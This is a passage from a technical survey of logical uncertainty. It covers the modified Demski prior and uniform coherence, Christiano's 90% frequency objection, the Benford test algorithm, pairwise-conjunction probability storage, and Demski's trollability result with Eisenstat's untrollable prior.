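PA now gets positive probability without any extra symbols. Suppose a k-bit program prints the axioms of PA, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The first random input starts with this program with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the process then keeps the entire list if PA is consistent. PA therefore has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. The same argument works for every list of axioms that a program can print and that is consistent with the base theory, so this prior satisfies uniform non-dogmatism.

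The modified prior also changes each sentence's minimum probability. A program that prints φ by quoting it is longer than φ by a fixed number of bits, so a sentence of n bits has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some constant c. This bound is slightly lower than Hahn's minimum. But a sentence with a million symbols and a simple pattern may have a program of a few hundred bits, which would make its minimum far higher than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾.

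*Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* answers the objection that we could draw the sentence "every sentence that program p prints is true" instead of drawing p. Unlike p, this sentence has a negation, "p prints some false sentence". The original process might draw the negation first and then have to discard the sentence that endorses p. This can happen even if p prints only theorems, because the negation can still be consistent if the false sentence comes at a nonstandard position in the list. No program can block such a p, because an earlier list can exclude p only by contradicting finitely many of the sentences that p actually prints, and no consistent list can contradict theorems.

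If an infinite list of sentences is inconsistent, some finite part of it is too, so a search will eventually find the contradiction. The modified prior is therefore also limit-computable. At stage t of one approximation, the program draws 2ᵗ random inputs, runs the machine on each for 2ᵗ steps, and tests each resulting list against those already kept. Each test searches for a contradiction for a number of steps equal to an exponential tower of t twos. For t = 4, this means 16 inputs, 16 machine steps per input and 65,536 search steps per test. For t = 5, the number of search steps per test has 19,729 digits.

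### Uniform coherence

Coherence in the limit barely constrains a program's guesses at any finite stage. Garrabrant therefore defined a stronger property, uniform coherence, which MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) renamed inductive coherence. This property concerns the guess at stage n for the n-th sentence in a sequence, so a program can't satisfy it merely by getting each sentence right eventually.

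Let Mₙ(φ) be the guess for φ at stage n. In the published definition, a sequence of sentences is quickly computable if a program prints the n-th sentence within a time polynomial in n. The guesses are uniformly coherent if

- the guess for a contradiction tends to 0;
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever the sequence φ₁, φ₂, ... is quickly computable and the base theory proves that each sentence implies the next;
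- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 whenever the three sequences are quickly computable and, for each n, the base theory proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true.

For example, let φₙ be "program f outputs 0 on input n", let ψₙ be "f outputs 1 on input n", and let χₙ be "f does neither". Exactly one of these is true for each n, so the three guesses must add up to nearly 1 for all large n, even if f needs far more time on input n than stage n allows. *Uniform Coherence 2* extends this to slow programs by using whichever sentence a program has printed most recently.

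*The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* contains a proof due mainly to Fallenstein. The proof of the third condition uses a program that prints "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for n = 1, 2, 3, .... Every sentence it prints is a theorem, so no consistent list can exclude the program. As the stages go on, the approximation draws this program early and keeps it with probability tending to 1.

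A program that prints only φₜ has to specify t, which adds a number of bits roughly proportional to log t. Its probability in each draw therefore shrinks only like a power of 1/t. Stage t has 2ᵗ draws, so the program almost certainly comes up, as do similar programs for ¬φₜ, ψₜ, ¬ψₜ, χₜ and ¬χₜ. The proof search has enough time to find contradictions that depend only on connectives, so the probability that it accepts exactly one of φₜ, ψₜ and χₜ tends to 1.

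The second condition uses a family of programs. If each sentence implies the next, the truth values in any complete theory change at most once, from false to true. For every i, some program prints the sequence with its first i sentences negated, and another program prints it with every sentence negated. Exactly one of these programs prints only sentences of the random theory, and the approximation almost certainly keeps that program in the end. The guess for φₜ therefore tends to 1 if the theory contains any of the sentences, and to 0 otherwise. On average over the random theories, Mₜ(φₜ) then tends to the probability that at least one of the sentences is true.

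Garrabrant and colleagues show that Mₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 for any easily printed sequence of theorems φₙ, even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow much faster than the time available. This is because we can put a contradiction in place of both ψₙ and χₙ, and the guesses for contradictions tend to 0. The guesses for each fixed sentence φ also converge, because the constant sequence φ, φ, φ, ... is quickly computable, and the third condition makes the limit coherent.

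The guarantee is stated in terms of stages, each of which takes an enormous amount of computation. The proof does not carry over to the original Demski prior, because an early draw there can deny that all the sentences in a list are true. Some approximation to the original prior may still be uniformly coherent. Uniform coherence also does not rule out other faults, and Demski later questioned how well the modified prior predicts random data.

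### Can a single completion of PA have positive probability?

Under the original Demski prior, no single completion of PA has positive probability. In Demski's grammar, putting a negation sign in front of a sentence multiplies its probability of being drawn by a fixed factor q. Suppose that every sentence kept so far belongs to a completion T. If a sentence in T is still open, meaning that the kept sentences neither prove nor refute it, then its negation is also open, lies outside T, and is q times as likely to be drawn. The next informative draw, meaning the next draw of an open sentence, therefore falls outside T with a probability of at least q/(1 + q), which is 1/11 if q is 0.1. By Gödel's theorem, finitely many sentences never imply all of T, so the process produces T only if infinitely many informative draws all belong to T. With q = 0.1, the first hundred all belong to T with a probability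 of at most (10/11)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00007, and the bound tends to 0 as the number of draws grows.

The argument applies to every complete theory that is not equivalent to the base theory plus finitely many axioms. If the base theory is pure logic, the argument covers Tarski's complete theory of the real numbers, which needs infinitely many axioms. The modified prior gives that theory positive probability because a program can list its sentences.

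No program can list a completion of PA, so no finite number of draws can produce one under the modified prior either. True arithmetic has probability 0 under every limit-computable prior. To see why, suppose a completion T has positive probability p. Along T's path through the tree of complete theories, the probabilities of the nodes tend to p, so some node ν on the path has probability below 1.5p. If a sentence φ is in T, then P(ν ∧ φ) is at least p, because T contains both ν and φ. If φ is not in T, then P(ν ∧ φ) is below 0.5p. The computable approximations to P(ν ∧ φ) therefore eventually stay above 0.75p if φ is in T and below 0.75p if it is not. This makes T limit-computable, which Tarski's theorem rules out for true arithmetic.

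PA does have limit-computable completions, such as the one the Lindenbaum construction produces when it follows a computable list of sentences. Whether the modified prior gives any of them positive probability appears to be an open question. The proof for the original prior paired each open sentence with a negation of comparable weight, but an infinite list has no single negation. A program could instead print the negation of one open sentence from the list, but it would have to specify which one. If the earlier lists already imply the first billion sentences, for example, the program needs extra bits to specify a later one, and there is no fixed limit on how many bits it may need.

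## Do these priors learn from examples and frequencies?

A prior can learn a universal claim from examples if the claim starts with positive probability, and both versions of the Demski prior give every consistent universal claim a positive probability. Learning from frequencies is harder. If someone learns that exactly 90% of a long list of unrelated statements are true, each statement should apparently get probability 0.9, but the original Demski prior may leave some of their probabilities near 1/2.

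### Learning that every case holds

Let φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... be statements that the base theory neither proves nor disproves. For example, φ(n) could be Q(n), where Q is a predicate symbol with no axioms.

Let cₙ be the probability that the first n cases all hold. It never rises as n grows, so it tends to some limit c. Given that the first n cases hold, the next one holds with probability cₙ₊₁/cₙ. If "every n has φ" has a positive probability p, then cₙ is always at least p, so c is positive and the ratio tends to c/c = 1.

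We can also limit how many bad predictions the prior makes along the way. If a statement with probability q turns out to be true, call −log₂ q its surprise, so that a probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 1 bit. The surprises of the first n cases add up to −log₂ cₙ, which is at most −log₂ p. If p = 2⁻²⁰, the total surprise is therefore at most 20 bits, however many cases someone checks. It follows that

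- at most 20 cases had a probability of 1/2 or less just before they turned out true,
- at most 131 had a probability of 0.9 or less, and
- at most 1,379 had a probability of 0.99 or less.

None of this requires the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues need that condition because they want the universal claim itself to become certain. Without it, the claim's probability can converge to 0.75, as in the earlier example. But the probability that all the remaining numbered cases hold is c/cₙ, which still tends to 1, so the remaining doubt is only about objects that are not ordinary numbers.

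If p is 0, as it was with most of Carnap's measures, examples can never make the universal claim probable. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) objects to a uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens for this reason. Scientists have seen only a tiny fraction of all ravens, yet they strongly believe that all are black.

The 20-bit limit doesn't determine when the surprises will come. The Demski prior also gives positive probability to "φ fails for the first time at n", and a higher probability if n has a short description. If this sentence has a 60-bit code for n = 10¹⁰⁰, the prior always gives an exception there a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁰. Most numbers about that size need more than 300 bits just to write down. So even after a long run of successes, the prior gives a slightly higher probability to an exception at a round number than at its neighbours.

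### The 90% example

The preference for short descriptions matters much more with frequencies. Hahn reports an objection that Paul Christiano raised to the original Demski prior. Suppose that the process is as likely to draw Q(n) as ¬Q(n) for every n, and that we condition on X, the claim that exactly 90% of the statements Q(1), ..., Q(10¹⁰⁰) are true.

In Hahn's account, the process tosses a fair coin for each of these statements as it comes up. After about 2 · 10⁹⁹ statements, about 10⁹⁹ are false. X allows no more false ones, so the remaining 8 · 10⁹⁹ must all be true. If the statements came up in a uniformly random order, each would have a probability of 0.2 of being decided by a coin toss, and would be true with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as it should be.

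But short sentences tend to come up first. Q(7) is almost certain to be among the first 2 · 10⁹⁹, so its probability stays near 1/2. The same is true of some enormous numbers that have short descriptions. Hahn's example is roughly the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of π · 7^7^7^7, which probably look as random as any others.

A probability of 1/2 is a serious error because it affects all the short statements at once. We would expect about ten in a hundred of them to be false, but fair coins make at least 35 false with probability above 0.999. The prior therefore makes it nearly certain that short statements break the general trend, although nothing connects a statement's length with its truth.

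One of the workshop's participants later distinguished generalisation, which goes from examples to a rule or a frequency, from specialisation, which goes from a known frequency to a single case. The participant thought most existing proposals could generalise, but Christiano's example is about specialisation.

### Is this really conditioning?

In an online discussion of the workshop, a commenter objected that Hahn's account doesn't describe conditioning. If the statements are independent and fair, every assignment of truth values is equally likely. Conditioning on X removes the assignments with the wrong number of true statements and leaves the others equally likely. By symmetry, every statement then has probability 0.9, whatever its length.

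The commenter gave an example with three atomic sentences a, b and c, and the claim q that exactly one of them is true. Fair coins give each of the eight assignments probability 1/8. Three of the assignments satisfy q, so conditioning on q gives each sentence probability 1/3. Hahn's procedure instead assumes q from the start and tosses the first coin for a. Sentence a then has probability 1/2, while b and c have only 1/4 each.

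Hahn replied that q is itself a sentence, so the process can draw it. Suppose the process settles a first, then q, and then b and c. The runs in which q is true divide as follows:

- a and q are both true with probability 1/4, and b and c must then be false.
- a is false and q is true with probability 1/4, and then b and c have an equal chance of being the true one, so each gets 1/8.

Together these runs have probability 1/2. Conditioning correctly on q therefore gives probability 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c, the same as Hahn's procedure.

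Whether this reply also works for X depends on how the process usually makes X true. Fair coins can produce exactly the right number of true statements by luck, or the process can draw X before it has settled most of the statements. If X has a 200-bit code, the first draw produces it with probability at least 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. For comparison, these are the chances that fair coins make exactly 90% of N statements true:

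| N | Chance with fair coins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶² |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | about 2 to the power of −0.53 · 10¹⁰⁰ |

With a hundred statements, luck is far more likely than an early draw of X, so the commenter's symmetry argument is nearly right. With a thousand, an early draw is more likely by a factor of about 10¹⁰¹. With 10¹⁰⁰, the probability of luck is negligible. If these were the only two ways X could come out true, Christiano's objection would be correct for long lists, even with proper conditioning.

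### Simple rules that imply the frequency

Demski replied that there are other ways. For example, the rule "Q(n) is true exactly when n is not divisible by 10" is a short sentence that implies X. Conditioning on X rules out every theory with the wrong frequency, so rules like this become much more probable. There are ten such rules, one for each last digit that could mark the false statements. If they are equally probable, together they give every statement probability 0.9, including the short ones. Demski thought Hahn's estimate came from an unrepresentative part of the distribution.

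The result therefore depends on which sentences the grammar favours. Suppose that, given X, the ten rules have three quarters of the probability, and runs that draw X and then toss coins have the other quarter. A short statement then has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. It would be within 0.01 of 0.9 only if the rules had at least 97.5% of the probability. But the chance of drawing a rule and the chance of drawing X each depend on the length of a single sentence, so we have no general reason to expect either to be negligible.

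Another participant then asked how the prior would behave after someone had observed a very large number of statements, 90% of them true, with no other detectable pattern. Would it give each of the next 10¹⁰⁰ statements a probability of 0.9, or would it give those with short descriptions probabilities closer to 1/2?

Demski's answer was that a theory can make statements probable without settling them. Its axioms might make Q(n) true exactly when F(n) or G(n) is, where F and G are new predicates with no axioms of their own. If F(n) and G(n) are like fair coins, Q(n) has probability 3/4. More predicates can bring this closer to 0.9. For instance, "F(n) or G(n) or H(n), or both I(n) and J(n)" has probability 29/32, or about 0.906.

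These figures are only approximate, because the process may draw Q(n) itself instead of F(n) or G(n). Take the rule with F and G, and suppose that Q(n), F(n), G(n) and their negations are equally likely to come up next:

- Q(n), F(n) and G(n) each make Q(n) true.
- ¬Q(n) makes it false.
- ¬F(n) and ¬G(n) each leave it open, with an even chance.

The probability of Q(n) is therefore (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 2/3 rather than 3/4. Demski accepted that statements with short descriptions might still end up with probabilities closer to 1/2.

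He also argued that the prior cannot do too badly where Solomonoff's universal prior does well, since the two are not very different. The comparison he had conjectured in 2012, exponential equivalence, is too weak to support this for random data. It allows the total surprise to double, for example, which hardly matters for a rule that takes 20 bits to learn. But a random sequence in which 90% of statements are true has an unavoidable surprise of about 0.47 bits per statement. Doubling this gives 0.94 bits, and a prior that gave every statement a probability of 0.53 forever would stay within that limit.

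### Hahn's suggested repairs

Hahn lists three ideas for solving the problem, none of them fully worked out. One is Christiano's weighted entropy, which abandons random drawing altogether.

Hahn thinks the most promising way to handle frequencies is to change the claim that we condition on. "90% of the statements are true" would become "a statement chosen at random according to the weights μ is true with probability 90%". The weighted average of the statements' probabilities would then have to be 0.9, and the short statements, which have larger weights, could not all stay at 1/2. The language cannot express claims about μ, so Hahn suggests adding symbols for it and extending the definition of coherence to cover them.

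The new claim would have to describe a chance, not the actual total weight of the true statements. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the claim says that the true statements have a total weight of exactly 0.9. In binary, 0.9 is 0.1110011001100..., and no other sequence of digits gives the same number. The claim would therefore determine whether each statement is true: the first three are true, the next two false, the next two true, and so on.

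The remaining idea uses compression. If the truth values in a list of statements don't behave like independent fair coin tosses, we can describe them with a shorter list of other sentences. For example, a typical list in which 90% of the statements are true needs only about 0.47 bits per statement. If the process tossed coins for the sentences in the shorter list, it would get the right frequency in the original one. Hahn suggests that this might happen automatically if the process drew sentences in groups, or by how much they express as well as by length.

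A participant in the online discussion proposed the simpler method of drawing sentences uniformly from a finite set S instead of favouring short ones. If S contains all the statements Q(n), they come up in a random order and get the right probability of 0.9. Another participant replied that a uniform choice no longer favours simple theories, which the prior was meant to do. A uniform choice also makes the result depend on S, as counting truth assignments did.

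### The Benford test

All these proposals concern statements that the base theory leaves open. People also use frequencies to judge statements that they could settle by calculation if they had time. A coherent prior doesn't help with these statements because it gives them probability 0 or 1 from the start. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore studies programs that must give a probability within a time limit.

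Their example uses a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3. In its notation, 3↑¹k is 3ᵏ, 3↑ⁿ1 is 3, and otherwise 3↑ⁿk is 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1)). Then 3↑¹3 is 27 and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

Under Benford's law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so it is 1 with probability log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103. Mathematicians have proved this for the sequence of all powers of 3. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1" tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The test assumes that the much sparser sequence 3↑ⁿ3 also follows the law, which is likely but unproven. Any other sequence that grows fast enough and follows the law would also work.

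A program could pass by having the number 0.30103 written into it. To exclude this, Garrabrant and colleagues define a general version of the test. It covers any series of sentences whose truth values no fast program can tell apart from the tosses of a biased coin. They call such a series an irreducible pattern with probability p. Its sentences must all be provable or refutable in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and a program must be able to recognise them within the time limit. There must also be a constant c such that, if any program W of K bits selects some of the sentences within the time limit, the share of true ones among the first m selected differs from p by less than

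c K √(log log m) / √m.

For a 20-bit program, a million sentences and c = 1, this allows a difference of about 0.03. The square roots come from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the frequency in a series of random tosses differs from its expected value. If independent tosses of a biased coin determined the truth values, the series would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. A program passes the general test if its probabilities tend to p on every irreducible pattern, whatever p is.

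### An algorithm that passes

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues looks for a suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar sentences whose frequency it can use. To find a probability for the N-th sentence, it considers pairs of short programs X and Y that both select that sentence. X represents a possible reference class, and Y represents a way of narrowing it down. The algorithm goes through the sentences that both programs select until it reaches one that it cannot prove or refute in time. Let m be the number it has settled by then, and F the share of them that are true. A candidate probability P gets a penalty equal to the larger of

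- the length of X in bits, and
- |F − P| √m / (K √(log log m)), where K is the length of Y in bits.

For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the lowest penalty that any X can achieve. It scores each P by the highest of these penalties across all Y, then outputs the P with the lowest score.

Let Z be the program that recognises an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let N be one of its sentences. If P is close to p, the definition of an irreducible pattern ensures that choosing X = Z keeps the penalty below a fixed limit C for every Y. If P stays away from p, suppose Y = Z. Any X of at least C bits has a penalty of at least C. There are only finitely many shorter programs, and for each of them F tends to p as m grows, so the second part of the penalty grows without limit. For example, with p = 0.301, P = 0.5 and a 20-bit program Y, the second part is about 6 after a million sentences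 and about 58 after a hundred million. The algorithm must therefore choose a P close to p when N is large.

The algorithm's running time is at most a constant times T(N) N⁴ log T(N), where T(N) is the time limit for the programs it tests. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that a single algorithm can learn the frequencies of all irreducible patterns.

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in the preprint version of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, also consider what happens to a single sentence ψ. The algorithm gives each sentence only one probability, so they follow its probabilities for the equivalent sentences ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ and so on. These tend to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. If it is neither, it is unclear whether they converge. The preprint leaves open whether any program can pass the general test and also converge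 to a coherent distribution. The later algorithm in *Logical Induction* has a similar ability to learn frequencies, and its probabilities converge to a coherent distribution.

### Why a good overall record is not enough

A more obvious approach to the Benford test would copy Solomonoff by drawing random programs until one has given the right answer to every question so far, then using it to answer the next. Garrabrant explains in his post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that this approach probably fails the test because it selects programs for getting all their answers right together.

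He later gave an example with numbers. Let f(n) be a bit that takes about 2ⁿ steps to compute, and that looks to any faster program like a coin with a 1/3 chance of giving 1. We ask for the bits of a sequence E in order, allowing about n² steps for the n-th bit:

- The even bits are E(2k) = f(2k), so the right probability of a 1 is 1/3.
- The odd bits E(2k + 1) are 1 if f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) differ, and 0 otherwise. The right probability of a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

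By the time a program must answer for bit 10ᵏ, it has enough time to compute f(2k + 1). That value and the program's earlier answer for bit 2k + 1 together imply a value for f(10ᵏ). A program that now gives a different value must have made a mistake somewhere, so the selection removes it. The surviving programs are mostly those that copy or reverse their earlier answers, and they give a 1 with probability 4/9 or 5/9. The right probability is still 1/3, because the earlier answer was only a guess and contains no information about f(10ᵏ).

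### Random data and the modified Demski prior

The modified Demski prior also draws programs, but these print lists of sentences, so they can skip some of the questions. Demski argued that the prior therefore fails to learn even a simple frequency. Suppose a coin that lands heads 30% of the time decides whether S(1), S(2), S(3), ... are true, where S is a predicate with no other use, and someone who has learned the first N − 1 results wants a probability for S(N).

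Among programs that print only sentences of the form S(n) or ¬S(n), some have printed a value for every result so far. Those whose values have all been correct predict S(N) well, with a combined probability close to 0.3. But each new result eliminates a fraction of them. A 30% coin has an entropy of about 0.88 bits per toss, so after a thousand tosses their total weight falls to about 2⁻⁸⁸⁰.

Other programs print nothing about the first N − 1 results and start at S(N), so no earlier result can eliminate them. Such a program needs perhaps 20 bits to specify N when N = 1,001, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest of the program. These programs soon have far more weight than the ones that have learned from the data. Their predictions don't depend on the data, so they would be the same for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

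Demski thought the restriction to certain sentences was not important. He called the argument a proof sketch with a hole, because he could not rule out that programs that print values for only some of the earlier results would rescue the prior. He considered this very unlikely, since a program can show that it has learned something only by risking elimination.

A rough count supports him. Suppose a program prints values for the positions on a list, where N follows m earlier positions. To avoid being ruled out, it must print the right values for those m positions, which takes about 0.88m bits. A second program can use the same list but print only the value for the (m + 1)-th position, which takes little more than log₂ m extra bits, plus a fixed overhead. If m is large, the second program has more weight, even though the earlier values have not tested it. This is not a proof. If the overhead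 is 200 bits, programs that have passed up to about 240 tests could still dominate.

The argument has a more serious problem, the same one the commenter raised about Hahn's example. Demski's weights are correct if we add the known results to the base theory and run the random process again, but not if we condition on those results. In the original process, a run whose first list doesn't cover the first N − 1 results still has to get them right from later lists, so its weight must include the probability that it does.

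Conditioning does let the modified prior learn the frequency. Some k-bit program can use the random bits that follow it to imitate a 30% coin and print the results as values for S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on. As with the program for PA, the first draw has probability 2⁻ᵏ of starting with this program, in which case the process keeps the program's list. If B(x) is the probability that the coin produces a series of results x, the prior therefore gives x a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ B(x).

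By the standard argument for Solomonoff's prior, this limits the total expected extra surprise, compared with that of someone who knows the coin's bias, to k bits. If k is 100, the expected number of predictions wrong by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence. With probability 1, the prediction for the next result tends to 0.3. The same inequality holds for the results taken in any order, and the prior's joint probabilities for all the unseen results, including those whose statements have short descriptions, also approach the correct ones.

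For the modified prior, this answers the question about random data with 90% true statements, but not what happens if someone conditions directly on X, with no data. A program that imitates a 90% coin has a probability of only about 10⁻⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁶⁶, of making exactly 90% of 10¹⁰⁰ statements true. Another program might print X, after which short programs could still settle the short statements one at a time. Which program has more weight depends on the universal machine.

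The proof also doesn't apply to the original Demski prior, because a single sentence cannot contain infinitely many coin tosses. A rule can pass the randomness on to new predicates such as F and G, but the process may soon draw a universal claim about F and keep it. Demski expected the original prior to have trouble with random data too, but did not work out the argument.

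## Can such a prior guide a reasoner who has not yet found the proofs?

A coherent prior can't express doubt about an unproved theorem, so a reasoner who is still looking for proofs needs probabilities that break some rules of coherence. According to *Logical Induction*, the statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950. Several later authors proposed that the reasoner should make ψ at least as probable as φ only after proving that φ implies ψ. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the reasoner finds the proof.

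### Storing probabilities for pairs

In *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, a 2014 MIRI report, Paul Christiano suggests a fast algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. In one part, a reasoner keeps a changing list of n sentences. A full distribution would need a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, which is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 sentences. The reasoner stores only the probability of each sentence and of each conjunction of two, which is 1,275 numbers for the same 50 sentences.

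The probabilities of single sentences and of their pairwise conjunctions can record many logical relations. If P(φ ∧ ψ) = 0, the two sentences exclude each other, and if P(φ ∧ ψ) = P(φ), then φ implies ψ. But these probabilities don't capture some relations between three sentences. Suppose A and B are independent, each with probability 1/2, and C is true exactly when A and B have different truth values. Any two of the three sentences then look independent. The reasoner can recover part of the connection by adding A ∧ B to its list of sentences, since A ∧ B excludes C.

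The algorithm also drops the requirement that some distribution over the 2ⁿ combinations fit the stored numbers. It requires only that their matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that the sum of cᵢcⱼP(φᵢ ∧ φⱼ) over all i and j is at least zero for all real numbers c₁, ..., cₙ. Every coherent distribution meets this condition, because the sum is the expected square of the total of cᵢ over the true sentences. A program can check the condition in roughly n³ steps.

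Some impossible beliefs also pass this check. Suppose three sentences each have probability 0.5, and any two of them are both true with probability 0.15. Each pair then has opposite truth values with probability 0.7, so the expected number of such pairs is 2.1. But at most two of the three pairs can have opposite truth values.

To update on φ₁, the algorithm treats the matrix as the covariance matrix of a normal distribution with mean 0, then finds the closest such distribution in which φ₁ has probability 1. This is fast because the relative entropy between two normal distributions has a simple formula. However, the forum post *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions* points out that the result can differ from P(φᵢ ∧ φ₁)/P(φ₁). For example, if φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and each has probability 1/2, learning φ₁ raises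 the probability of φ₂ to 0.625.

The post suggests using the sentences' probabilities as the means of the normal distribution. Conditioning on one sentence then gives the right ratio, but conditioning on two can give nonsense, because a normal distribution allows truth values other than 0 and 1. Suppose three sentences each have probability 1/3 and almost certainly exclude one another. The distribution puts nearly all its probability on truth values that add up to about 1, so someone who learns that two of the sentences are true gets a probability close to −1 for the third. Maximising entropy with truth values restricted to 0 and 1 would avoid this, but the calculation is intractable in general and easy only in special cases, such as when the links between the sentences contain no loops.

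### Giving probability to impossible cases

*On Learning to Prove* (Huang, 2019) starts from a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities, some of which may be contradictory. The list comes from Jaakko Hintikka, who first divided possibilities by kinds of object using one-place predicates, then extended the method to relations. He kept the number of kinds finite by limiting the depth of a description, meaning how many quantifiers can be nested inside one another.

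In a language with one relation, <, an object x is either less than itself or not. There are eight cases for a second object y, depending on whether x < y, y < x and y < y hold. At depth 2, the kind of x depends on its relation to itself and on which of the eight cases occur, so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds. Each kind either exists or does not, which gives 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possibilities.

These possibilities form a tree, because each one splits into more detailed ones at the next depth. The reasoner divides a total probability of 1 among the branches, and a sentence's probability is the total probability of the possibilities in which it is true. No program can decide in general whether a possibility is contradictory, so the reasoner gives contradictory possibilities positive probability until it refutes them. A theorem can therefore have a probability below 1, and two equivalent sentences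 can have different probabilities.

Huang calls beliefs reasonable if they give probability 0 only to possibilities that the reasoner has refuted. He presents the method as a thought experiment, because the number of possibilities grows much faster than exponentially with depth.

### How selected proofs can mislead a reasoner

Another approach is to start with a computable distribution that respects only the connectives, and to condition on each theorem once it is proved. Such a distribution treats ∀x φ(x) and φ(3) as unrelated until a proof connects them. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post by Abram Demski, shows that someone who presents only correct proofs, but chooses which ones, can push this reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence up and down forever.

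The proof builds on an idea of Scott Garrabrant's. Suppose P is computable, respects the connectives, and gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. Let φ be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

- Some theorem τ has P(τ | φ) below 0.6. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional probability of at least 0.6 and every refutable sentence one of at most 0.4, so a program could separate the two, which is impossible.
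- Since τ is a theorem, so is φ → τ. Conditioning on φ → τ removes the cases where φ is true and τ is false, but none of the cases where φ is false. It therefore multiplies the odds of φ by P(τ | φ), which is less than 0.6.
- The new distribution meets the same assumptions, so we can repeat the process. Ten repetitions reduce a probability of 1/2 to less than 0.01.

Doing the same with ¬φ in place of φ raises the probability of φ again. Alternating between the two makes the probability swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever.

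Each update can be reasonable on its own. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which implies that we can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reduce someone's confidence in the axiom. The problem arises when a reasoner sees only the consequences that count against a sentence, or only those that count for it.

The problem also affects sentences that PA can settle, because selected proofs can push their probabilities far in the wrong direction before the reasoner sees the decisive proof. It can arise without a hostile teacher, and Demski was more worried that reasoners might mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order.

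Someone who discussed the result with him suggested that the reasoner errs by ignoring how the proofs were selected. If a person shows us only red balls from a pit, what we should conclude about the other balls depends on whether that person picked the ones we saw at random.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids endless swings by including an assumption about how proofs arrive. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) explains that this prior uses the same process as the Demski prior, but requires only propositional consistency. The process keeps a random sentence unless the logical connectives alone show that it contradicts the sentences already kept.

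Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the kept sentences as the sequence of facts the reasoner will learn. When the n-th proof establishes θ, the reasoner conditions on "the n-th sentence in the sequence is θ", not just on θ.

The earlier example with the atomic sentences a and b shows the difference. Under the Demski prior, the probability of a was about 0.55. If we condition on a → b being true, the probability of a falls to 23/66, or about 0.35, partly because a → b is true in every run where ¬a comes up first. If we condition instead on a → b being the first sentence drawn, we exclude those runs, and the probability of a is 5/12, or about 0.42.

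Learning a proof therefore only fixes the next sentence in the sequence, and the random process continues from there. As before, let w(φ) be the chance of drawing φ. As long as φ is open, the next draw produces φ with probability at least w(φ) and ¬φ with probability at least w(¬φ), so the probability of φ stays between w(φ) and 1 − w(¬φ) whichever proofs are learned.

The limits on how far a sentence's probability can swing are weak for long sentences. One commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* noted that the drawing chances add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a chance above any given level. For example, fewer than a hundred can have a chance above 0.01, and the probabilities of all the others could still swing between 0.01 and 0.99. Another noted that under this prior the next sentence is always an ordinary random draw, however one-sided the proofs have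 been so far. A reasoner using it therefore never learns that someone is selecting the proofs.

A stronger result is that if the reasoner eventually finds a proof of every theorem of PA, the probability of each sentence converges to a limit that doesn't depend on the order in which the proofs are found. To see this, take a sentence φ that PA leaves open, and a finite set F that contains φ and is large enough that the chance of drawing a sentence outside F is at most w(φ)/100. As long as φ is open, the next draw is at least a hundred times as likely to be φ as to fall outside F. The probability is therefore at least 0.99 that the process settles φ before it draws any sentence outside F.

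The outcome within F depends only on which truth assignments to F the proofs have ruled out. There are finitely many assignments, so the proofs eventually rule out all the ones they ever will. After that, the probability of φ can vary by at most about 0.01. A large enough F makes this bound as small as desired.

The limit is the Demski prior with PA as its base theory. If PA refutes some combination of truth values, the denial of that combination is a theorem, so its proof eventually turns up. The proofs therefore end up excluding exactly the assignments that contradict PA. Eisenstat's method approaches this prior through probabilities that a reasoner can calculate and update by conditioning at every stage.

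If a prior excludes only sentences that contradict earlier ones by their connectives alone, a program can calculate its probabilities to any given accuracy within a time that we know in advance. Truth tables can detect these contradictions, although this can take exponential time. We can also work out how many draws are enough. If φ and ¬φ each have a 0.001 chance of being drawn each time, the probability that φ is still open after 6,905 draws is at most 0.001. The Demski prior has no such limit on computing time, because a contradiction may have an arbitrarily long proof.

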